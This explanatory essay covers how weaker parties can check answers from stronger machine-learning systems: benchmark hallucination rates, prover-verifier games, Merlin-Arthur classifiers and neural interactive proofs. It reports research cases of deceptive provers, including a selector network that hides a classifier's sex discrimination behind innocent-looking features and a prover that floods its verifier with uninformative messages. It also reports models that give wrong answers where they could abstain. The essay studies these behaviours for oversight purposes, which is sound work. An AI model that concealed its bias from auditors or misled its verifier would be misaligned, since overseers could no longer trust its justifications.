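# Checkable Reasoning and Explanation as Grounds for Trusting High-Stakes Machine Decisions

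## Why trust has lagged behind accuracy

Checkable reasoning and explanation are two kinds of support for a decision that a machine-learning system makes or recommends. Checkable reasoning is evidence for the answer in a form that a weaker but trusted party can test. An explanation describes how the system arrived at the answer. Both matter most for high-stakes decisions, where an error seriously harms someone, such as a diagnosis, a bail ruling or a loan refusal. The doctor, judge or lender has to decide whether to act on a single output, usually without the means to redo the work behind it.

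Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the performance of machine-learning systems had improved at a staggering rate, but our ability to know when to trust their decisions had not kept up, which limited their use where errors are costly. That observation still holds. The paper lists some familiar weaknesses of deep networks, which can be fooled by small deliberate changes to an input, behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and can make wrong predictions with great confidence. A system with all these faults can still score very well on an ordinary test, because the test cases usually resemble the training data and nobody has tampered with them.

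### What an average leaves out

Suppose a system reads chest scans and gets 95 out of 100 test cases right. That score helps a hospital choose between two products, but it is much less useful to a doctor looking at one scan. At that rate, about fifty of the next thousand patients will get a wrong answer, and the doctor can't tell from the score which fifty. The error rate may also be different at the hospital if its scanner or patients differ from those in the test.

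A confidence figure beside each answer helps somewhat. If the system is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it marks "90% confident" are right. The figure still describes a group of answers, though a smaller and better chosen one.

Models have become far more capable since 2021, but the gap is still easy to measure. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields that include health and law. It reports accuracy and "hallucination rate" separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that declined every question it could not answer correctly would have a hallucination rate of zero.

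Only one model beat OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on accuracy in November 2026, but when Astra failed to produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of holding back, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate varies widely among other leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

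A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether any one of its answers is right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, about 93 of every 100 answers it gave were right. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, so about 79 of every 100 answers it gave were right. Opus 5.5 therefore got more questions right than Carbon, but any one of its answers was less dependable. Even with Carbon, a user can't tell from these figures which seven answers in a hundred are wrong. The test covers recall of facts, so the percentages may not hold in a hospital or a court.

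### A maze and three responses

Researchers have responded to the trust problem in three ways. Some have the system supply evidence for its answer, which another party then checks. Others explain the decision, often with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Others try to make the model's workings visible, either by building a model simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation or by studying a neural network's internal parts to learn what each computes.

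*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze task similar to one from the human experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022). A neural network receives a picture of a maze, say 50 squares by 50, and answers that there is a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who doubts this can solve the maze from scratch. Fok and Weld observe that a person who has no time for that must either trust the network blindly or ignore it.

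If the network draws a path through the maze, a person can trace it and confirm that it starts at the entrance, ends at the exit and never crosses a wall. Checking a path through 150 squares takes 150 small steps. The check works even if the network is bad at mazes in general or somebody trained it carelessly.

Suppose instead that the answer arrives with a list of the 200 pixels that most influenced it. The pixels may cluster along a promising corridor, which looks reassuring, or in an empty corner, which looks odd. Either way, the person still doesn't know whether the maze has a path. Fok and Weld criticize "feature importance" explanations in general for the same reason. Highlighted features that match a person's intuition tend to confirm what the person already believed, and the person can often explain away features that clash with it.

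Inspecting how a solver works can give more reason to trust its answers than the pixel list does, depending on the solver. A competent reader could verify that a ten-line search program is correct for every maze, and then accept its answers without a drawn path. In a large neural network, she might find internal parts that seem to trace corridors. That would be evidence about how the network usually works, but it wouldn't establish whether the network had worked properly on this maze.

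A drawn path can confirm that a maze has a path, but it cannot confirm that a maze has none. If the line crosses a wall, the person can reject the line, but a path may still exist because the network may have drawn a bad one. A different sort of evidence would work for mazes without a path. When the entrance and exit both lie on the outer edge and no path joins them, an unbroken run of wall must separate them, and a network could trace that wall for the person to follow. The limitation here therefore comes from the form of evidence that the two parties agreed on. For many harder questions, nobody knows of short evidence for a "no" answer.

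### Prover, verifier, certificate

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, has names for the parts of this example. The network is the *prover*, the capable but untrusted system that gives an answer and supports it with evidence. The person tracing the path with a finger is the *verifier*, the trusted but weaker party that decides whether to accept the answer. A short program could do the same job. The drawn path is a *certificate*, evidence that makes an answer much easier to check than to find. The form of the evidence and the rule for testing it together are the *justification protocol*. For the maze, the prover submits a list of squares, and the verifier accepts if the first is the entrance, the last is the exit, and each square opens directly onto the next.

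Two properties make such a protocol worth having. In the definition that Anil and colleagues use, a verifier is *complete* if there exists a prover that can always convince it of "yes" when "yes" is correct. It is *sound* if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the correct answer is "no". In symbols, let f(x) be 1 if maze x has a path and 0 if it has none, and let V(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts the list of squares z for maze x. Then:

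- Completeness: for every x with f(x) = 1, there is some z with V(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x with f(x) = 0, V(x, z) = 0 whatever z is.

The maze rule is complete, because every real path passes the test, and sound, because every list that passes is a real path. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

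Completeness guarantees only that a good enough prover could succeed. The actual network may fail to find a path in half of the solvable mazes, which makes it less useful but does no harm to a verifier who treats a failed certificate as no answer. Soundness covers every possible prover, including one built to deceive, so the verifier doesn't have to judge the network's training or aims. The verifier does have to apply the rule correctly, and to the right maze. If the picture leaves out a locked door, a path can pass the check and still lead to that door.

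Checking a certificate also has to take less work than redoing the calculation. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) makes much less effort a requirement of verifiable computation, in which a weak computer hands a calculation to a strong one and needs proof that the result is right. It is easy to certify the wrong thing this way, because the proof establishes only that the strong computer ran the calculation it received, not that the calculation was a good one to run. For the maze solver, such a proof would establish that the network outputs "there is a path" for this picture, even if the maze has no path.

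### From NP to interactive proofs

The oldest version of this arrangement in complexity theory is the class NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of a Hamiltonian graph, a network of points and links in which some round trip visits every point exactly once. Showing one such trip proves that the graph is Hamiltonian.

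Fok and Weld compare the maze to the hardest problems in NP, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time. The comparison is loose, because a computer can search an entire maze in time proportional to the number of squares. In the example above, the path only reduces the computer's work from 2,500 squares to 150. That is a large saving for a person with a pencil, but a certificate becomes really valuable to a computer on problems where search would take too long.

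In a 1985 extended abstract, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described interactive proofs, which extend NP by letting the recipient ask questions and by allowing a very small chance of error. They suggested that the recipient might wrongly accept a false statement n bits long with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ.

In a variation on the maze example, the verifier uses random questions to check a claim that a single drawing cannot establish. Take two mazes, each a map of named rooms with corridors between them. The prover claims that they are different, meaning that no renaming of the rooms would turn one map into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, renames all its rooms at random, and asks the prover which map it was. If the mazes differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the renamed map doesn't reveal which one was picked,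 so the prover can only guess and has an even chance of being right. After twenty rounds, the probability that a false claim is still accepted is about one in a million. Soundness here means that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted, except with a small probability that the verifier knows and can reduce by asking more questions.

The 1989 paper also pointed out that a certificate can reveal more than the answer. Someone who sees the round trip learns the route as well as the fact that one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues defined zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Such a proof can justify an answer without explaining it, since by design the recipient learns nothing about why the statement is true.

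### Faithful accounts and checkable answers

Researchers who work on explanations judge them by *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. An answer is *checkable* for a given verifier if that verifier can test its justification with completeness and soundness, exactly or approximately. Checkability concerns whether the answer is true rather than how the model produced it, and either property can occur without the other.

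Suppose the exit square in the training pictures was slightly brighter whenever the maze had a path, and the network learned to rely only on that brightness. Its makers add a separate search program that draws a path whenever the network answers "yes". If the path drawn for one maze is valid, the answer is correct and checkable, and a person can safely walk the route. But the path is an entirely unfaithful account of how the network reached its answer.

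Suppose we replace the search program with an excellent method for finding influential pixels, and it correctly reports that the network's answer depended only on the exit square. This explanation is faithful, and it usefully shows the person that the network's "yes" is very weak evidence, but she still does not know whether the maze has a path. Fok and Weld allow for this case. They say that, at best, an explanation of the process exposes a glaring fault and lets the person disregard the advice.

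An explanation can include both a faithful record and a certificate. For example, a search program can print each square as it visits it, which gives the record, and then print the path it found, which is the certificate.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases, because they think an explanation helps the decision-maker only so far as it lets her verify the recommendation. They exempt debugging and auditing from this claim, and the brightness example suggests they are right to. A developer who learned about the exit square would withdraw the network, even if every path drawn so far had been valid. She would have learned from the faithful explanation that future paths could be wrong, which she could not have learned by checking the past ones.

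Their claim is harder to accept where no certificate is available, which they think is most of the time. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend concerns the future, so on the day of the hearing the judge has nothing comparable to a path to trace. Other tasks fall in between. When a model answers a factual question and shows a passage from a trusted source, the reader can check the answer against the passage and catch some of the guesses that Artificial Analysis counts. When a model judges the mood of a review and highlights the words that swayed it, the reader gets a description of the process but must still judge the mood herself.

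A programmer can write the verifier's rule for mazes in a few lines. For many other questions, nobody knows what form the evidence should take or how to test it. Anil and colleagues proposed having machines learn the protocol by training a prover network and a verifier network with competing objectives, a setup they called a prover-verifier game.

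## The prover-verifier game

The prover and the verifier are both neural networks, trained without being given a description of good evidence. The prover takes a case, such as a picture, and produces a message. The verifier takes the same case and the message, and produces a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts each network to lower its own *loss*, a number that measures how badly it performs its task. The verifier is trained to give the right answer, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes", whether or not that is right.

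### Two losses

Let x be the case, z the prover's message, and y the correct answer, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let p(1 | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives to "yes" after seeing x and z, and p(0 | x, z) the probability that it gives to "no". The losses are averages over the training cases, written E:

- Verifier's loss: E[−log p(y | x, z)]
- Prover's loss: E[−log p(1 | x, z)]

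The formulas differ in one place. The verifier's has the correct answer y where the prover's always has a 1.

The prover and verifier cooperate when the claim is true and compete when it is false. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 1, and a probability of one tenth gives about 3.3. Suppose a maze has a path and the prover's message brings the verifier to 90% "yes". Both networks then have a loss of 0.15, and a message clear enough to bring the verifier to 99% would lower both losses. If the maze has no path and the verifier again reaches 90% "yes", the prover's loss is still 0.15 but the verifier's is 3.3, and any change that lowers one loss raises the other.

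The competition gives the verifier an incentive to check the prover's messages. A message that amounts to "the answer is yes" is useless to the verifier, because the prover would send it every time. To lower its loss, the verifier must respond to messages that the prover can produce only when the answer is "yes", such as a valid path through a maze.

Anil and colleagues state the goal in terms of *recall*, the share of true "yes" cases to which the verifier answers "yes", and *precision*, the share of the verifier's "yes" answers that are correct. Some prover should be able to bring recall to 100% (completeness), and no prover should be able to bring precision below 100% (soundness).

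In the game, only a "yes" comes with evidence, like the path drawn through the maze, so anyone who applied it to a real decision would have to choose which answer counts as "yes". A hospital that mainly fears missed tumours would want "this chest scan is clear" to be the claim that needs proof, since a false "clear" does the most harm. But it may be much harder to find short evidence that a scan is clear than to point at a tumour.

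The verifier also has to be too weak to solve every case alone. Otherwise, it could ignore the prover's messages and still have no loss. In small experiments, researchers have to create this weakness by limiting the verifier's size or input. Anil and colleagues expect such limits to be unnecessary on problems that are already hard, such as searches through a huge number of combinations, where a modest network can check a solution that it could never find.

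### Who commits first

The outcome depends on the order of moves as well as the losses. A player moves by committing to a strategy, which for a network means a set of weights. The prover can move first, the verifier can move first, or both can move at once. The particular case can also be revealed before, between or after the moves, which makes eight orderings in all.

Anil and colleagues analyzed the equilibria for each ordering. When both players move at once, the game is at a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy alone. When one player leads, the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader has picked the strategy that serves it best, given that the follower will make the best possible reply. The analysis assumes that at least one of the verifier's available strategies is complete and sound, so the only question is whether the game leads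 to such a strategy.

| Order of events | Do the equilibria match complete and sound protocols? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, case | Exactly | Nothing |
| Verifier, case, prover | Exactly | Nothing |
| Both at once, then case | Partly: every such protocol is an equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, case | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
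| Prover, case, verifier | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Case, then both at once | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Case, verifier, prover | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Case, prover, verifier | No | The verifier needs no proof |

Half of the orderings fail because the verifier chooses its strategy after the case is revealed, so the strategy only has to work for that case. "Always answer yes" has zero loss on a maze with a path, as does "always answer no" on a maze without one. Anil and colleagues call such a verifier the "trivial verifier". A rule for checking evidence is useful only if the verifier must commit to it before the case is revealed.

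Suppose instead that the verifier commits first and the case comes later. The prover then finds the messages that work best against the verifier's rule. If the rule is incomplete, there is some true case that the prover cannot win with any message. If it is unsound, there is some false case that the prover can win with the right message. Either way, the verifier has a positive loss. A complete and sound rule has zero loss, and one is available by assumption, so a verifier that seeks the lowest loss must choose such a rule. Conversely, once a complete and sound protocol is in place, neither player has a reason to change, because the verifier has zero loss and the prover already wins every true case and cannot win a false one. It makes no difference whether the prover commits before or after seeing the case, because its strategy can include the best message for each possible case.

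This is the paper's central positive result, and later work has kept the verifier-first form. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the theorem in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, for a game they used to train language models. Kim and Lee (2026) proved another version in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, for a game in which a separate model rewrites a finished solution in checkable form.

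When the players move at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, by the same reasoning, but it is not the only one. In another, the prover sends the same message every time, and the verifier, which is too weak to solve the cases alone, gives "yes" a probability of 50% whatever the message. The prover gains nothing from sending better evidence, since the verifier doesn't respond to it, and the verifier gains nothing from reading the messages, since they carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, because neither player benefits from changing unless the other changes too.

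Prover-first play fails in a less obvious way. Once the prover has committed, the verifier can learn how often each message accompanies a true claim and set its probabilities to match. Its average probability for "yes" then equals the share of cases in which "yes" is right. If that share is one half, the average is 50% no matter what the prover sends. Informative messages can only spread the probabilities around this average, and because the loss is logarithmic, spreading them raises the prover's average loss. A prover that leaves the verifier at 50% on every case has a loss of 1. If its messages move the verifier to 90% on half of the cases and 10% on the other half, its loss is the average of 0.15 and 3.3, or about 1.7. With perfectly informative messages the loss is infinite, because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero on the false cases. The prover therefore does best by sending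 uninformative messages. The paper's name for this outcome is "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

### The binary erasure channel

An equilibrium is only useful if training can reach it. Networks learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each lower the loss, and the process can stall or circle without settling. Anil and colleagues therefore analysed a problem small enough to solve on paper.

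The case is a single bit, 0 or 1, which the verifier can't see. The verifier has to work out from the prover's message whether the bit is 1. The prover can send the token "1" only when the bit is 1, and the token "0" only when the bit is 0. It can also send a blank token at any time. The problem is named after the *binary erasure channel*, which in information theory is a channel that delivers each bit either intact or blanked out. The token "1" is a certificate that nobody can forge, so accepting "1" and rejecting everything else is a complete and sound protocol, but the verifier starts out without this rule.

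Let a be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and let b be the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. The rest of the time it sends a blank. If both bits are equally common, the verifier's best response is to answer "yes" to "1", "no" to "0", and to give "yes" this probability when it receives a blank:

(1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

This is simply the fraction of blanks that come from a bit of 1.

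If a and b both start at one half, blanks come equally from both bits, so the verifier gives them a 50% chance of meaning "yes". When the bit is 1, the prover does better with the token "1", which is certain to win, than with a blank, so a rises. When the bit is 0, the token "0" is certain to lose while a blank has an even chance, so b falls. By the time a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, nine blanks in ten come from a bit of 0, and the verifier gives a blank only a 10% chance of meaning "yes". This increases the advantage of sending "1" over sending a blank. The process ends when a reaches 1, at which point every blank comes from a bit of 0 and the verifier rejects them all.

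The paper proves that simultaneous gradient descent reaches this result from any starting point at which the prover gives every permitted token a nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the verifier learns faster than the prover and that the verifier's loss is adjusted slightly to keep the verifier from becoming completely certain.

If the prover leads, the same problem ends with the prover sending only blanks, for a loss of 1. If it instead sent the token "1" for half of the bits that are 1, its loss in those cases would fall to zero. But two-thirds of the remaining blanks would then come from a bit of 0, so the verifier would cut the probability it gives to a 1 to one third when it sees a blank, and the prover's average loss would rise from 1 to about 1.19.

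The verifier adapts to the prover in both calculations, which differ only in whether the prover takes that adaptation into account when it adjusts its messages. In the first, the prover treats the verifier as fixed at each step, and a series of small gains leads it to honesty. In the second, it anticipates that each honest message will make its blanks less believable. This is slightly uncomfortable because, at least in this small problem, the good outcome depends on a prover that doesn't look ahead, and a more capable prover might look ahead.

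Simulations with small networks and 16 tokens matched the first calculation's prediction. The verifier first learned that "0" meant 0, and it learned the full protocol after about 400 rounds of training.

### Finding the plus

The second task comes closer to checking evidence in a picture. Each image is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, coloured red or blue, and contains one plus sign three squares across. The prover sees the whole image and argues that the plus is blue by sending a message of 32 numbers. The verifier converts these numbers into positions for four viewing windows, magnifies what is in them, and passes the result to a very simple classifier. This classifier can recognise a plus only if it appears at an expected spot in the window, so the verifier depends on the prover to show it where to look, though it can ignore the message.

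Before the game began, Anil and colleagues trained the prover to recognise the colour on its own until it was right about 80% of the time. This helped with the coordination problem because the prover's first messages were then likely to have some connection with the answer, so the verifier was less likely to learn to ignore them. Oddly, training the prover fully in advance made the results worse.

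In the protocol that emerged, when the image contains a blue plus, the prover sends its position, and the verifier looks there and accepts. When the plus is red, the prover sends the position of whatever patch looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects. Nobody programmed the players to exchange coordinates, but the verifier's movable windows left them few other ways to use a message.

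#### The frozen verifier

High accuracy during training would not show that this protocol is sound. The prover's messages may contain some accidental feature that differs between true and false claims. A verifier that learns this feature will score well without checking anything, until it is paired with a prover whose messages lack it. A prover stronger than the one in training may also find tricks that the verifier did not encounter in training.

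Anil and colleagues tested for both problems by freezing the verifier, so that it could no longer adapt, and giving the other side more resources. In one test, they kept training the prover against the frozen verifier. In the other, they replaced the prover network with a powerful optimisation method that searched, case by case, for the numerical message most likely to make the verifier accept. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a second verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

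On the erasure channel, the game-trained verifier had a recall and precision of 1.0 under both attacks. On the plus task, its recall was again 1.0 under both attacks, and its precision was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. The verifier trained with a cooperative prover also had a recall of 1.0 on both tasks, but its precision was 0.0 in every case.

The paper's captions label this second score *specificity*, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and that must be the correct name. The comparison verifier accepted every claim in a balanced set, which gives a precision of 0.5 but a specificity of 0. Its original prover had never had an incentive to mislead it, so the two could use any signal to mean "yes", such as one of the blank tokens. A hostile prover that replaced the original could then send that signal for every case.

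The gap between 0.99 and 0.0 is strong evidence that the conflict on false cases produces the checking. It doesn't show how the game compares with other ways of making a network hard to fool, because the comparison verifier had no training in resisting deception.

A score of 0.99 is also less reassuring than it sounds if true claims are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 claims are true and someone optimises the evidence for every claim, true or false. The verifier accepts all 100 true claims and about 99 of the 9,900 false ones, so about half of the claims it accepts are false. The plus results come from the best of four training runs, at the point when the verifier best resisted optimised messages. Its performance fluctuated throughout training, so anyone who wanted to use such a verifier would have to run the stress test repeatedly, on cases with known answers, to decide when to stop training.

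### Limits of the guarantee

The stress test can reveal an unsound verifier but can't prove that one is sound. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept false justifications that are hard to find. A sceptic could try all 16 tokens on the erasure channel, but nobody can try every list of 32 numbers. The optimiser searches by following the slope of the verifier's score, so it can miss a weakness that no slope leads to. By contrast, anyone can read the maze rule in the previous section and see why no false path could pass.

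The theorems rule out such hidden weaknesses only at an exact equilibrium, and training doesn't reach one. Kirchner and colleagues point out that there is no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks. Anil and colleagues did not search for one directly, because calculating how the follower will respond to each change by the leader takes too much computation. They trained for a Nash equilibrium instead and used the stress tests to check whether it was also a verifier-first equilibrium. They warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

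If the equilibrium is only approximate, it could matter a great deal to someone whose case is unusual, because the losses are averages. If a false claim comes up once in a million cases and the verifier accepts it with 99% confidence, that error adds less than 0.000007 to the verifier's average loss, which is far too little to notice in training. A case that never comes up adds nothing, so Kirchner and colleagues restrict their proof to inputs that have some chance of occurring. Even in theory, the guarantee doesn't cover a patient whose condition was absent from the training data.

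Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguish a guaranteed limit on the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the prover does, from a guaranteed average error rate over a range of tasks. A doctor reading one scan wants the first guarantee. An exact equilibrium would provide it for every case that can occur, but a trained verifier with a good test score offers only the second, although the score is stronger evidence if it comes from cases in which an opponent was trying to win. They also observe that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models to produce output that a weaker verifier can check more easily, which is a more modest use than certifying single answers.

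Training also requires cases with known answers, because the verifier's loss contains y. A hospital may have these for past scans if biopsies later settled the diagnosis, but this version of the game cannot be trained where nobody ever learns the right answer. The theory also assumes that a complete and sound protocol exists and that the verifier can carry it out. Both tasks in the paper have an obvious protocol, and the paper leaves problems with no known protocol to future work.

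Even when the game succeeds and the verifier can check the answers, a doctor or judge would have to trust the verifier, which is itself a trained network. The messages in the plus task are lists of numbers meant for a network, and the researchers worked out what they meant by looking at where the verifier's windows landed. Anil and colleagues suggest designing verifiers that resemble human perception, in the hope that the evidence would then make sense to people too.

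The exact match between equilibria and good protocols also requires a verifier that follows a fixed rule and never accepts a false claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that these conditions confine the game to problems in NP, and that the match fails without them. Its counterexample is a problem with four inputs and a verifier that chooses at random between two rules. The verifier accepts every true claim and accepts a false one at most five-eighths of the time. This is a valid interactive proof under the usual definition, which requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1. But the prover can change its message to raise the chance that one false claim is accepted from three-eighths to five-eighths, so the valid protocol is not an equilibrium. The same problem also has equilibria that are not valid protocols. If one input is much more common than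 the rest, a verifier can have a lower average loss by getting that input right, even if it then accepts false claims on others. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base their own game on the worst case instead of the average, though they note that the worst case is harder to train for.

Finally, the prover sends one message and the verifier cannot reply. This rules out tests in which the verifier asks questions, such as the earlier one for telling two mazes apart. Anil and colleagues mention that the message could encode a network that answers the verifier's questions, but they tested only messages that the verifier reads once.

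## More rounds and more provers

Later researchers gave the verifier more than a single message from a single prover. Some added a second prover that argues against the first, and others let the verifier ask questions and choose each one after receiving the previous answer.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses a second prover to fix a flaw in a common kind of explanation. In the original arrangement, one network looks at a whole picture and selects a small part of it, and another network has to name the picture's class from that part alone. Even if the classifier is accurate, the selected part may not be a good reason for its answer.

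That conclusion is wrong. Suppose every picture shows either a boat or an island, and sea and sky are equally common in both. The selector can send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The classifier learns this code and labels every picture correctly, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. The selector has already classified the picture and encoded the label in its choice of patch.

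A Merlin-Arthur classifier has two selectors. Merlin picks features that help Arthur, the classifier, name the correct class. Morgana picks features from the same picture to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the features and may answer "don't know". The code for boats and islands now fails, because Morgana can send the sky from a boat picture and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid this mistake, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to sea and sky whoever sends them, so Merlin has to send something that only boats have.

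#### From error rates to informative features

Completeness and soundness can be measured as error rates on test pictures. Let ε_c be the share of pictures for which Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features, and let ε_s be the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. With two classes, each error rate is the higher of the rates for the two classes. The *precision* of a feature is the share of pictures containing it that belong to the same class as the picture Merlin took it from. A patch of sea has a precision of 50%, so it doesn't help Arthur tell boats from islands when the two are equally common.

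Wäldchen and colleagues proved a lower limit on the average precision of Merlin's features:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. If B, κ and α are all 1 and both error rates are 5%, average precision is at least 90%. Learning which of two equally likely classes a picture belongs to provides one bit of information. These features provide at least 0.53 bits on average, according to the paper's formula.

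The other two quantities, α and κ, are harder to determine. α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed in finding features that convince Arthur. A weak Morgana makes ε_s look good even if Arthur is easy to fool, and a small α corrects for this. κ measures a property of the data that the paper illustrates with a set of fish and fruit pictures for which κ is 6. Class A has six pictures with one fruit each, all different, and a seventh with six different fish. Class B has six pictures with one of those fish each, and a seventh with all six fruits. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either. Yet if Merlin sends fruit for A and fish for B wherever possible, Arthur gets twelve of the fourteen pictures right, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two.

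If κ/α were 10 in the earlier example, the guaranteed precision would drop from 90% to about 60%, and the guaranteed information to about 0.03 bits. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small and α is not, but say they cannot currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset. The guarantee therefore depends on two measured numbers and two assumed ones. On small tables of data, though, Morgana need not be weak, because a computer can try every option. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose a feature of seven columns from 14.

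The guarantee is also an average over pictures, but here we can infer something about single cases from the average. If average precision is 99%, at least nine in ten of Merlin's features must have a precision of 90% or more, since otherwise the average would be below 99%.

#### A classifier that tries to hide its bias

The more telling of the paper's two experiments used census records. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send just one column of each record, and penalised Merlin for sending the column marked "sex". When they ignored soundness, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the discrimination continued while the explanations looked innocent. When they trained for a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin sent "sex" again despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped Merlin from sending that column, but Arthur's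 accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

The other experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, restricted to two digits at a time. Enough of these pictures share a feature to estimate its precision directly. The guaranteed precision was always below the estimate, as it should be if the assumptions hold. It was close to the estimate when Merlin could send many pixels and far below it when Merlin could send only a few.

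Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring classifier by bringing their own Morgana. This would work only if the auditor's Morgana had as much computing power as the company's Merlin. Even then, passing the test would not show that the decisions were fair. The researchers removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the census experiment because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could use them to communicate it. Such columns pass the test because they are informative. The auditor learns which column the decision used but still has to judge whether using it was discrimination.

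Pixels work poorly for this exchange when pictures are large, because the search is hard and people struggle to interpret the result. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) therefore use a separate, pretrained model to turn the picture into a list of concepts, from which Merlin and Morgana choose. They report better results than the pixel version on complex images. They also state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theorem as motivation and do not measure the precision it guarantees. Their version also adds a source of error, because Arthur's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the concept list.

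### Letting the verifier ask

Merlin and Morgana each send one message, as the prover does in the basic game. Hammond and Adam-Day built a framework that covers all these games by specifying the players, who can hear whom, who speaks when, and what each player tries to minimise. Complexity theory then indicates which problems each protocol could handle with ideal players, meaning provers with unlimited computing power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time and may toss coins.

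| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prover-verifier game | One | One | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | One | MA |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two, with the same aim | Many | NEXP |

MA is NP with a verifier that may use randomness. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and complexity theorists believe it is far larger than NP. NEXP is larger still and includes problems whose certificates would be exponentially long. In the two-prover protocol, the provers may agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start, so the verifier can cross-examine them like suspects in separate rooms.

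In the single-prover version, the verifier minimises W₁ + W₀ and the prover minimises W₁ − W₀, where W₁ is the verifier's highest chance of error on any true claim and W₀ is its highest chance of error on any false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly the valid interactive proofs, a correspondence that fails in the basic game when the verifier uses randomness. They also designed versions that add a zero-knowledge requirement, partly because a model's owner may not want its answers to help someone copy it.

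#### Graphs and buggy programs

Their first experiment used pairs of small graphs, with about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether renaming the points of one graph would turn it into the other, as with the two mazes in the first section. Its network was too shallow to tell every pair apart on its own. By questioning the prover, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while the basic game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement. The task favours questions because the verifier can easily test the prover by picking a random point in one graph and asking for its partner in the other. A verifier that can't send messages can't run this test, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the test is harder to learn with two provers. The result shows that networks can discover a questioning strategy for themselves, but the task's bias towards questions means it doesn't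 compare the protocols fairly.

The second experiment, which is closer to ordinary work, used 4,877 programming problems. Each had a correct solution and a copy in which a language model had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, served as the provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day retrained each model on the conversations that had earned it a reward. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two versions of Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol gained the most, around 11%.

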